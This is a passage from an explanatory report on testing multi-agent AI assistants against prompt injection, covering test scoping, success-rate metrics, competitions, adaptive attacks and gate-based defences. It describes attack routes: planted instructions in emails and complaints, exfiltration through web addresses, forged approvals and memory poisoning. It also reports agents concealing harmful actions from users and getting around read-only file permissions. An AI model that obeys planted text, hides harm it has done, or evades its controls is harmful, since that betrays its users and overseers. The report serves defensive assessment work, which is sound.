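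Stopping rules prevent testers from ending the assessment when the results happen to look good. Suppose an attack works in one run out of ten on average. A batch of ten runs has a 35% chance of showing no successful attacks. If the team makes an irrelevant change after each batch with a successful attack and tries again, the chance of getting a clean batch within three tries is 72%, although the system is no safer. The team should specify in the scope, before testing begins, how many runs it will complete, what would make it stop early and what it will rerun after a repair.

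### A scope for the company assistant

The assistant has three main sources of untrusted data: web pages, incoming email and the fields that customers write. It has two protected actions: sending email outside the company and changing a customer record. Matching each source with each action gives six pairs, each with its own route.

| Source | To an outside email | To a changed record |
|---|---|---|
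| Web page | Reader → orchestrator → messenger | Reader → orchestrator → records agent |
| Incoming email | Reader → orchestrator → messenger | Reader → orchestrator → records agent |
| Customer-written field | Records agent → orchestrator → messenger | Records agent alone |

Only the last of the six pairs, from a customer's field to a changed record, can run entirely within one agent. Tests of single agents would therefore miss the other five. They could also miss part of the last pair, because the orchestrator might paste a complaint into a new instruction to the records agent.

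With 20 attack variants for each pair and 10 repeats of each variant, the plan needs 6 × 20 × 10 = 1,200 runs. The written scope might look like this:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| System | All four agents, their tools, shared memory and filters, in the versions and settings that staff use |
| Protected properties | No customer data sent outside, and no record changed, unless a member of staff asked for it |
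| Attacker | An outsider who can publish pages, send email and file complaints, and who knows the agents' names and tools |
| Interfaces | Admission, message transfer, and authority transfer and action in every run, with a check of whether an alert fired |
| Authority | A test account that can read and change every customer record |
| Exclusions | Compromised agents, attacks on shared components, delayed attacks through memory, and the email supplier's servers, all reported as untested |
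| Attack budget | 20 variants and 10 repeats per pair, with texts written for this assistant |
| Severity | Any breach of a property counts as a failure; irreversible breaches rank highest |
| Stopping | Finish all 1,200 runs unless real data escapes; after a repair, run the whole plan again with new variants |

Some of these exclusions are debatable. The plan resets shared memory before every run to keep the runs independent, so it can't detect an instruction that takes effect only in a later session. Adding a delayed version of every attack would double the plan to 2,400 attack runs, and each delayed version would need a second session. If several agents write to the memory every day, the extra testing is probably justified. Excluding attackers who control an agent is easier to defend while the company runs all four agents itself, but it would be a poor choice if a supplier ran the messenger.

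OWASP also advises checking that the controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. Ten harmless runs for each pair would add 60 runs and show whether the reader opens the test page and whether the email tool works, so that nobody mistakes a broken tool for a successful defence. The team would have to protect outsiders from stray messages throughout, and decide in advance which changes to the assistant require another assessment.

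The plan measures resistance to planted instructions, so it would not find harms that arise without an attacker. Finding them requires separate runs that check other properties, such as a limit on which agents receive each customer's private details.

### What published guidance recommends

OWASP's testing page is close to a template for such a plan. It divides penetration tests, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would, into four layers: the model's reasoning, tool use, the supporting infrastructure and communication between agents. Testers should try planted instructions on every external surface and send forged tool calls directly to the software that grants access, bypassing the model. If only the agent's instructions prevent a forbidden action, the forged calls will expose that weakness even when the model follows its instructions.

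The page's main reference for attack exercises is a red-teaming guide by OWASP's AI Exchange and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It recommends testing whole workflows and the dependencies between agents as well as isolated models. OWASP also published the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which applies OWASP's list of agent threats to systems with several agents.

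The best-known OWASP document on agents is a list of ten risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced it with these entries:

1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
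9. exploitation of human trust
10. rogue agents

OWASP (2025) released its list of ten risks on 9 December 2025, and that edition was still the listed one a year later. OWASP's announcement cites real incidents for six of the ten, but none for insecure communication between agents or cascading failures, the two entries that depend most on having several agents. The list is useful for spotting risks that an assessment has missed, but the assessor still has to choose the attacker, the budget and the stopping rule.

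In September, OWASP (2026) announced a revised list of ten risks for LLM applications, with rankings that take thousands of real incidents into account. It also announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which concerns controls that operate while agents run. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project has a testing manual with eight phases, which was open for public comment in July. The first phase covers planning, scoping and rules of engagement, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual. For companies that hire outside testers, OWASP publishes criteria for distinguishing realistic testing from "jailbreak-only" services, which focus on getting a model to break its rules.

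The US standards agency NIST has promised more specific guidance, in the form of a series of control overlays for AI, but has not yet published it. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls, with guidance, adapted from a general baseline. One of the five planned overlays is for multi-agent systems. It was still only a proposed use case on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page, last updated on 20 October 2026, and the only draft outline of an overlay there was for predictive AI.

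The project's new name follows a September executive order that tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The multi-agent overlay still covers the same kind of system. Until NIST publishes it, no company can truthfully claim to have followed it.

Singapore's starter kit for testing LLM-based applications is voluntary too. Its 2025 consultation draft covered four risks: made-up facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The last two apply directly to the company assistant. But a tester could check both by typing prompts and reading final answers, so a multi-agent assessment would also have to cover the routes between agents.

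### What the law requires

This guidance is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes it compulsory, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act will bind companies that provide high-risk AI systems. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems, and must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses.

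Article 15's wording is broad enough to cover a planted instruction that passes between agents. It doesn't name prompt injection or set a number of test runs, so a provider still has to justify its own scope.

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

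The company assistant would probably not count as high-risk while it only handles complaints and customer records. If the company used the same four agents to rank job applicants, the system probably would. The EU's data protection law already applies in both cases. Its Article 32 requires security that matches the risk, including, where appropriate, regular testing of the measures that protect personal data.

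### How much the frameworks cover

Relying on a single framework can leave gaps in an assessment. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, grouped into nine categories, using a three-point scale for each threat. The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the agentic top ten, had the best overall coverage at 65.3%.

That figure is a coverage score and doesn't mean that OWASP fully addresses 65.3% of the threats. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework achieved majority coverage of any single category. The lowest average scores were 1.23 for non-determinism (the same input can lead to different behaviour) and 1.34 for data leakage. The researchers had expected an average of at least 2.

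OWASP scored highest for the design phase, while a US Defense Department toolkit scored highest for development and operation. This suggests that an assessor would do better to combine frameworks than to rely on the one with the highest overall score.

The threat list is a serious weakness of the study. Nguyen and colleagues asked a generative AI model to invent threats to each part of a typical system and to explain why each threat was specific to agents. The first pass produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI then reviewed them for accuracy and relevance. A more detailed search for published evidence of each threat was unfinished when the paper appeared.

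Some of the entries look redundant or only loosely connected to groups of agents. Two describe suggestions that run tools without showing the user, so a framework that omits this problem could lose marks twice. Another concerns browser extensions that hijack keyboard shortcuts on approval screens, which could happen with a single agent. The scores therefore measure how well each framework matches this list, and a different list could change the ranking. The finding that every framework has large gaps is more believable than the exact percentages, and it fits the unfinished state of NIST's overlay.

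## How is resistance to prompt injection measured?

The test plan for the company assistant calls for 1,200 attack runs. To calculate an attack success rate, the testers have to decide what counts as a successful attack and what to divide the number of successes by. These choices can change a published percentage more than tenfold, so a reader who doesn't know them can easily mistake a weak result for a strong one.

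### How testers score a run

Many tests follow the design of AgentDojo, the single-agent benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. Each run combines an ordinary user task, such as paying a bill, with an injected goal that the attacker wants achieved, such as a payment to a different account. The tester plants an instruction to carry out the injected goal in something the agent will read during the task, such as the bill itself.

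The agent works in a simulated environment with its own inbox, files or bank account. When it stops, a program checks the environment's final state to see whether the user task is complete and whether the attacker's goal has been achieved. For the company assistant, the program might check whether this week's complaints are in the manager's inbox and whether a customer record was sent to an outside address. The agent's own account of what it did doesn't affect the result.

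The assistant's leaking run would meet both conditions, because the manager and the attacker both got their emails. Testers report attack success alongside benign task success, the share of ordinary tasks completed when no attack is present, because an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks the agent completes while under attack, since hostile text can disrupt a task without achieving the attacker's goal.

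A low attack success rate can also be a sign of incompetence. An agent that fails to open the bill never reads the planted instruction, and one that can't use the payment tool can't pay the attacker. An upgrade that makes such a system better at its job might also make it easier to attack.

### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

Suppose that 12 of the company's 1,200 runs break a protected property, so the attack success rate per attempt is 1%. The plan has six pairs of an untrusted source and a protected action. If each pair counts as a scenario, the rate per scenario depends on how the 12 successes are spread across the pairs. If all 12 came from one pair, the attackers broke one scenario in six (17%), and the company could probably fix the system by repairing one route. If two came from each pair, the attackers broke all six scenarios, and the system has a more general weakness.

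Testers can also report success within *k* attempts, the share of scenarios where at least one of the first *k* attempts works. This measure is useful when an attacker can keep trying, such as an outsider who files a new complaint every day. If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the share is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Published attack success rates are well below what that formula predicts. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes a test of an agent that operated a computer through its graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern for that earlier model.

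| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if attempts were independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

About a fifth of the scenarios apparently withstood all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, although independent attempts with a 17.8% chance of success each would have succeeded in 86% of scenarios by the tenth try. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, if half of them gave way on 35.6% of attempts and the other half never did, the average per attempt would still be 17.8%, but the attacker could never succeed in more than 50% of scenarios. Success would also be lower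 than independent attempts predict if the attacker kept retrying slight variations of a failed text. In either case, testers have to run all 200 attempts because they can't calculate the success rate within 200 attempts from the rate for one.

The Opus 4.6 figures also depend heavily on the setting. With safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. The 78.6% and 57.1% figures match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, so they may come from only 14 scenarios. If so, one more scenario with a successful attack would raise the rate by about seven percentage points.

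The 4.7% and 17.8% figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the newer model is weaker. Different measures can share the name "attack success rate". Yang and colleagues found that 13 of the 44 evaluations they audited computed their own attack success rate, but these evaluations used different units and counted different events as successes. They warn that 60% in one benchmark may measure a different event from 60% in another, so readers can't rank or average the two figures unless the definitions match.

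Several studies already described define a successful attack differently. Alsheich and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the router chose the malicious agent. In the email test that The Next Web reported, an attack succeeded if the assistant saved the attacker's instructions to memory. Naik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if private data reached the attacker's address. A system could score badly on the first two measures without leaking any private data.

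Yang and colleagues recommend including the unit in the metric's name, as in "per-message" or "per-run" attack success rate, and defining which event counts as a success. Suppose a planted instruction gets three of the company assistant's four agents to repeat it, but no email leaves the company. The per-agent rate for repeating the instruction is then 75%, while the per-run rate for leaks is zero.

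### What two public competitions found

In competitions, many people with different skills and ideas attack the models and can revise their attacks after each failure. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces on Gray Swan's platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants elicited every target behaviour from every model.

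This competition included direct attacks, such as a user persuading a medical assistant to open another patient's records. Direct attacks had an average success rate of 5.7%, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks. The gap was wider for prohibited actions, such as unsafe use of a tool, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Testing only direct attacks would have missed these systems' greater vulnerability to indirect ones.

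The average success rate for both kinds of attack together was 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. The published rate is per session, and one session could probably contain several attempts. Averaging the rates of different models may also explain some of the gap.

A second competition, held in three waves, covered only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Each participant controlled one piece of the data the agent would read. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker puts text in a marketing message to make the assistant mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of its summary.

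Here an attack counted as successful only if it did harm and hid it from the user. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model scored its final reply for signs of the attack. Seven scenarios used only the check on actions, and two used only the check on the reply. By this standard, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

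Requiring concealment lowers those rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in roughly half of those cases. For Opus 4.5, the share was only about a quarter. Concealment matters because a user who notices an attack may be able to limit the damage. But a customer record is leaked whether or not the assistant admits it, so someone assessing confidentiality would want the higher rate, which counts every harmful action.

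Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they made 67,634 submissions. The overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission. Neither figure counts an unsubmitted attack as a success, even if it worked.

Attackers broke every model at least once despite these low rates, because they made thousands of attempts on each. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so a rate of 0.5% means about 60 successes. Over that many attempts, even a model with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would almost certainly have failed at least once. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

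A model that is vulnerable to prompt injection in one scenario may still resist it in most others. In the final results, which exclude four scenarios from a preliminary round, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A company choosing between the two learns more from this comparison than from knowing that both are vulnerable.

The results of the two competitions don't show how much of the difference between them comes from better models, because the conditions also changed. Participants in the 2025 competition broke every model on every behaviour, but each model faced about 82,000 attempts on average, roughly four times as many as in the later competition. The later competition also required concealment and used new scenarios.

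Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability within a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. But real attackers may be more skilled, send several messages over time, or not care about concealment, so a deployed system could be more vulnerable than these rates suggest.

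Attack success also varied with the kind of work. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that called tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. But Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more vulnerable when operating a screen (1.1% and 16.2%) than when calling tools (0.6% and 8.9%). A coding score is therefore a poor guide to how well the company assistant, which looks up records and sends email, will resist attacks. A model's general ability is also a poor guide, since neither competition found a strong link between ability and resistance.

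### Why fixed attacks overstate security

A fixed attack set is a list of hostile texts that testers write once and reuse on every system. It takes little effort to run and makes it easy to compare two versions of a system. But a real attacker who fails with one text will write another, and a defence that blocks the listed texts may do little against new ones.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes by attacking 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They used methods that generate candidate texts, score the system's responses and use the scores to improve the next candidates. Some of these methods were automatic, and the researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks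 raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

They tested two of these defences on AgentDojo. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%. An adaptive search raised the rate above 95% for both defences, and human participants found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. One successful attack presented the harmful step as something the user's own task required, and reminding the model of that task does little to stop this kind of attack.

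The rise from 1% to 95% comes partly from the number of tries, because a search can test many texts on the same scenario. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers large computing budgets, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, however much computing it took. Their figures therefore don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, but they do show that the original results near zero were not evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

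A model's score on a fixed set of attacks also depends on which models those attacks had already worked on. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and replayed them against every model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against the other models. A tester who collected attacks only from weak models could therefore give a strong model a perfect score, even though attacks that work on it already existed.

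A fixed set of attacks can still reveal a weakness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a set of 4,700 attacks selected from the 2025 competition. With one attack per behaviour, models violated their rules on 20–60% of the behaviours, and with ten, most models did so on nearly all of them. These attacks were hard to resist because they were recent and had already worked against strong models. But fixed sets become outdated quickly. None of the attacks in MultiAgentDojo worked against GPT-5.5, even without a defence.

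For the company assistant, the testers could run a fixed set of attack texts as a first check and repeat it after every update. They would then adapt the attacks by reading the log of each failed run to find where the instruction stopped. A filter might have caught the complaint, or the orchestrator might have left the instruction out of its message, and the testers would revise the text to get past that stage. They should report how many revisions they made and what they knew about the defences, because no success after 20 fixed texts is much weaker evidence of resistance than no success after 20 rounds of revision.

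### What developers report

Developers now publish figures for their own models, though rarely in the same units. Anthropic's are the most detailed of those below.

| Model | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% attack success without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% attack success |
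| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% attack success |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | Indirect injection | 97.13% robustness |

The Opus 5 results look like a large improvement. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the Gray Swan figure fell from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The zero for browser agents comes from tests in Anthropic's own software, so it doesn't apply to agents that other companies build around the same model. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios also don't rule out a low true success rate. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

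Unlike the Opus 5 figure, the GPT-6 Sol figure is better when it is higher. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) also gives OpenAI's result for direct attacks, which is 99.99%. If both figures are shares of attacks resisted, 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded (about 1 in 35), compared with 0.01% of direct ones (1 in 10,000). It would be unfair to rank GPT-6 Sol below Opus 5 by comparing this 2.87% with Opus 5's 2.0%, because the two developers used different tests and OpenAI's attacks may have been harder or easier.

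A newer model doesn't always resist attacks better, and its system card may not make this obvious. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one model with different safeguards. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, concluded from the system card covering both that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. They object that this decline is reported inconspicuously under a reassuring headline, and they found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. An assessor should therefore look for the result that best matches the planned use, even if the card's summary features a different one.

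Outside tests can find weaknesses that other benchmarks miss. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, runs a benchmark of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The attacks aim at serious outcomes such as data theft or ransomware. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes the benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm benefits commercially from finding such weaknesses, but a working attack is still evidence that a model with a clean record on other benchmarks can be vulnerable.

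### From a model's score to a system's score

Even an accurate score for a model may not apply to every agent that runs on it. In most of these tests, the hostile text is in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model should treat it as data. The company's messenger receives such text inside a request from the orchestrator, which it is supposed to obey. A model that ignores commands in a web page may still follow the same commands in such a request.

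A system's score also depends on how often hostile text reaches each agent. Suppose testers do 200 runs with a planted complaint that asks for customer records to be emailed to an outsider. The records agent retrieves the complaint in 180 runs, the orchestrator passes the instruction on to the messenger in 90, and the messenger emails the outsider in 18. The attack succeeds in 9% of all runs, but in 20% of the runs in which the instruction reached the messenger.

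Now suppose the company changes the orchestrator so that it always forwards complaints in full. The instruction reaches the messenger in all 180 runs, and if the messenger still follows it 20% of the time, 36 runs leak. The leak rate per run has doubled to 18%, although neither the messenger nor its model has changed. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting results by stage because an overall rate doesn't show whether an attack stopped at entry or passed through several agents before something blocked it.

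Multi-agent benchmarks can capture these effects, but they don't yet give a score comparable across systems. ACIARena defines separate interfaces for the multi-agent system, the attacks, the defences and the scoring method, so in principle a tester can replace one and keep the rest. RiskLab offers configurable parts for experiments and a registry where researchers can add new risk detectors. A2ASecBench uses a language model to adapt attack descriptions to different systems whose agents communicate through a common protocol.

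The three benchmarks use different formats for their tasks, logs, attacks and checks. Moving an attack from one benchmark to another would require an adapter, and a poor adapter could weaken the attack and make the system tested on the second benchmark look safer than it is. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend validating adapters, and changing one factor at a time while keeping the protected property and the definition of success the same.

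Many evaluations leave out details needed to apply their results to another system. Of the 44 that Yang and colleagues audited, 38 report which agents can communicate, 32 identify the models, and only 18 give the exact number of agents. Twenty record the full trace of each run, and another 20 record agents' messages or actions. The remaining four record only the outcome of an episode or the final output, so they can't show where a failed attack stopped.

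A full trace is not enough to explain a failure either. The log may show that the records agent retrieved a hostile complaint and that the messenger later sent an email, without showing that the complaint led to the email. Only one of the 20 evaluations with full traces explicitly maps which events depended on which. Yang and colleagues add that such a map doesn't prove causation, so the tester should also replay the run with one link removed. For the company assistant, the tester would give the messenger the same request without the planted sentence and check whether it still sends the outside email.

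## Which defences can be checked by design, and which only by attack?

If tests show that the company assistant leaks, the company will probably add a defence, which the assessor then has to judge too. Software outside the model enforces some defences, whatever the model does. If the email server lets the messenger's account send only to internal addresses, no wording in a complaint can change that, and an assessor can confirm most of it by reading the settings. Other defences depend on a model's judgement, such as a filter that decides whether a complaint contains an instruction. The assessor can't tell from the filter's code how it will judge a new text, and so has to test the filter by attacking it.

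*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues for enforcement outside the model. Once a model has read untrusted content, its tool call is only a request, so software should check the action and every value in it against a policy the model can't alter. The default paths the paper audited in LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit leave this check to the developer.

### What to inspect and what to attack

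The first three defences in this table work outside the model, and the other four depend on a model's judgement or on a statistical guess.

| Defence | What to inspect | What to attack | What would void the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | The rights that each tool's server enforces for each agent | Forbidden calls sent straight to the server, and permitted tools with the same effect | An agent can borrow or change another agent's rights. |
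| Authorisation gate | The policy, and whether every call has to pass the gate | Ways around the gate, and values that the policy doesn't check | The policy allows a harmful action. |
| Tracking where data came from | The label on each source, and how labels combine | Unlabelled fields, and values that depend on untrusted text indirectly | Someone labelled an untrusted source as trusted. |
| Trained resistance | The exact model version and settings | The whole system, with attacks adapted to it | The model changes, or an attacker finds a new method. |
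| Filter | Which text passes through it | Reworded and reformatted instructions, and harmless text | Hostile text arrives by another route. |
| Reviewing agent | What it reads, and whether its verdict is binding | Text written to persuade it, and harmless requests | It shares a blind spot with the agent it reviews. |
| Anomaly detector | Which events it records, and how fast an alert acts | Attacks that resemble normal work, and unusual but harmless work | Normal work changes, or the alert comes after the harm. |

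Permissions, gates and origin tracking still need to be tested with some attacks, because an inspection can miss a way around them. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tests six ways of changing an agent's memory file on Linux. Making the file read-only stopped the agent from overwriting it, adding to it or truncating it. The agent could still delete the file, replace it with another, or restore its own write permission. Three stricter controls blocked all six operations, but they also blocked an approved update to the memory.

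A single defence can also need both kinds of check. The router that Alsheich and colleagues built never reads agents' descriptions of themselves, so an assessor can rule out attacks through those descriptions by confirming that they don't enter the calculation. But the router converts each user request into numbers, and an attacker who can alter the request may be able to shift those numbers. The design lowered the success of such attacks by 20% compared with a similar router, so an assessor would still have to test for them. The researchers also assume that nobody has tampered with the test questions used to rank the agents.

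### Five questions about a gate before the messenger

Yang and colleagues compare defences by asking which path each one blocks, what it observes, when it can intervene, what it must trust and how the system recovers if the defence fails. Suppose the company puts an authorisation gate between the orchestrator and the messenger. For each task, the gate issues a permit listing the recipients the staff member chose on a form, and the email tool will not send to anyone else.

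| Question | Answer for the gate |
|---|---|
| Which path does it block? | Planted text that travels through the orchestrator to the messenger and causes an email to an address staff did not choose |
| What does it observe? | The recipients on the form and in the email, but not the email's content |
| When can it intervene? | Before the email leaves, so it can prevent this leak and not just report it |
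| What must it trust? | The staff login, the form, the stored addresses, and the email tool's refusal to send without a permit |
| How does the system recover? | Staff can cancel unused permits, but the gate can't recall a sent email or clean the shared memory. |

The assessor can read the code to confirm that no agent can create a permit, then send forged requests straight to the email tool. The assessor can also switch the gate off, after which the tool should refuse every email.

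Even a perfect email gate would not stop data from leaving through the reader. A planted complaint could lead the orchestrator to ask the reader to open a page on the attacker's server, with a customer's details in the web address, much as in the EchoLeak attack. This sends no email, so the gate would not block it. Preventing it requires a separate rule for the reader, such as a list of sites it may open.

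An attacker could also exploit the gate's reliance on stored addresses. If a complaint makes the records agent change a customer's email address to the attacker's, staff may later choose that customer on the form and send the attacker an email that the gate correctly approves. Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one step does not protect a system while another route to the same harm remains. The assessor should therefore list every tool that can send data out of the company and every record the gate relies on, then attack each one with the gate switched on.

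### What a gate stops and what it costs

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) built and tested a more general gate. Every tool call needs a signed, short-lived permit for one kind of action. Before issuing the permit, the gate checks, among other things, where sensitive values came from. It refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text, such as a transaction record, but allows it if the user also named that recipient.

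The gate lowered attack success on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both benchmarks for single agents. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate per attacked instance fell from 45.6% to 5.1% on AgentDojo and from 23.2% to 8.6% on InjecAgent. With GPT-5.4, it fell from 33.2% to zero on AgentDojo and from 12.0% to zero on InjecAgent.

Three kinds of attack still worked against GPT-4o. Some only aimed to make the agent write something, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent. Some changed a value the policy did not protect, and others supplied a protected value through a field nobody had labelled as untrusted. The gate used the same policy with both models, so these gaps were open for GPT-5.4 too. GPT-5.4's zeros therefore depend partly on how the model responded to a fixed set of attacks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave adaptive attackers to future work, and an assessor could start by targeting these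 three gaps.

Without any attack, the gate lowered task success by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Multi-CaMeL lowered it much more in its own tests. However, this gate lets the model choose its next step after reading untrusted text, so an attacker can still steer it towards any call that the policy allows. The researchers could also see the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote each AgentDojo policy. A company can't foresee its staff's requests as fully, so its task success might fall further.

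Some rules can't be checked by a gate that looks at one run at a time. For example, a scheduling assistant may be allowed to say when a manager is free, as long as the times it offers don't depend on why she is busy. Each offer looks harmless on its own, and a breach shows only when someone compares runs in which she is busy for different reasons. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a monitor of single runs can't detect such breaches without also raising false alarms.

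### A reviewer that fails behind a gate that holds

A defence outside the model should keep working when the model's judgement fails. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* with a pipeline of four agents. A Supervisor, which was ordinary software, passed each task to a Researcher that gathered information. A Validator approved or rejected the task, and an Executor carried it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and the Validator both ran on Gemma 4 31B. The team ran all 60 tasks, 36 permitted and 24 forbidden, three times for each main condition.

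The Executor can make two checks before it acts. It verifies a signed, single-use token tied to the task, and it looks up separately whether a written policy permits the action. The researchers tried two attacks with these checks on and off:

- In memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that forges approvals and holds the secret key for signing tokens.
- In agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieves a document with a forged statement that the task already has approval. The Validator then reads the Researcher's summary without knowing where it came from.

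Two rates measure the attacked agent and the final action separately. The judgement bypass rate is the share of forbidden tasks for which the Validator's review was skipped or ended in approval. The unsafe action rate is the share of forbidden tasks that the Executor carried out.

| Attack | Executor's checks | Judgement bypass rate | Unsafe action rate | Permitted tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
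| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Agent hijacking, with an Observer | On | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

The bypass rate under memory poisoning is 100% by construction, because the attack removes the review. The unsafe action rate still fell from 100% to zero when the checks were on, so a tester who counted only unsafe actions would not have noticed that the Validator was contributing nothing. If someone later loosened the policy, no second safeguard would remain.

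Safin and colleagues then removed the two checks one at a time, in a single set of 60 trials per condition. With only the token check, the memory-poisoning attack did as well as with no checks at all, because the attacker held the key and could sign valid tokens. With only the policy check, no unsafe action got through. Tokens might still stop an attacker without the key from forging or reusing an approval, but the study did not test that. A valid signature shows who issued an approval, but the system also needs a rule about what that issuer may approve.

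The count of zero unsafe actions also depends on the policy being right. In the main tests, the policy copied the labels used to grade the trials, so the result shows that the software enforced its policy, not that it could recognise a dangerous action. A second policy, written by hand without access to the labels, agreed with them on all 60 tasks and also allowed no unsafe actions, but the same group wrote both policies. For a defence of this kind, an assessor may learn more from an independent review of the policy than from running more attacks.

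Agent hijacking failed in a different way. The forged approval never got the Validator to accept a forbidden task, but it made the Validator so much stricter that it rejected about half of the permitted ones. That could be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the company. The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% reflects variation in the Validator's judgement, not a benefit of the Executor's checks, which act only after the Validator has approved a task.

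To reduce these false alarms, the researchers added an Observer, another call to the same model, which removes claims of prior approval from the summary before the Validator reads it. The share of permitted tasks that were blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator now approved 4.2% of the forbidden tasks, or about three of 72, but the Executor's checks stopped them all.

The forged claim was blatant and so easy for the Observer to detect, but subtler claims might get past it. The false-alarm rate without the Observer also varied widely between the three runs (the 95% interval is 28–70%). Like any defence that depends on judgement, the Observer needs to be tested with adaptive attacks. If it failed, the policy check would still be in place between the Validator and the database.

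### Four defences against 14 routes

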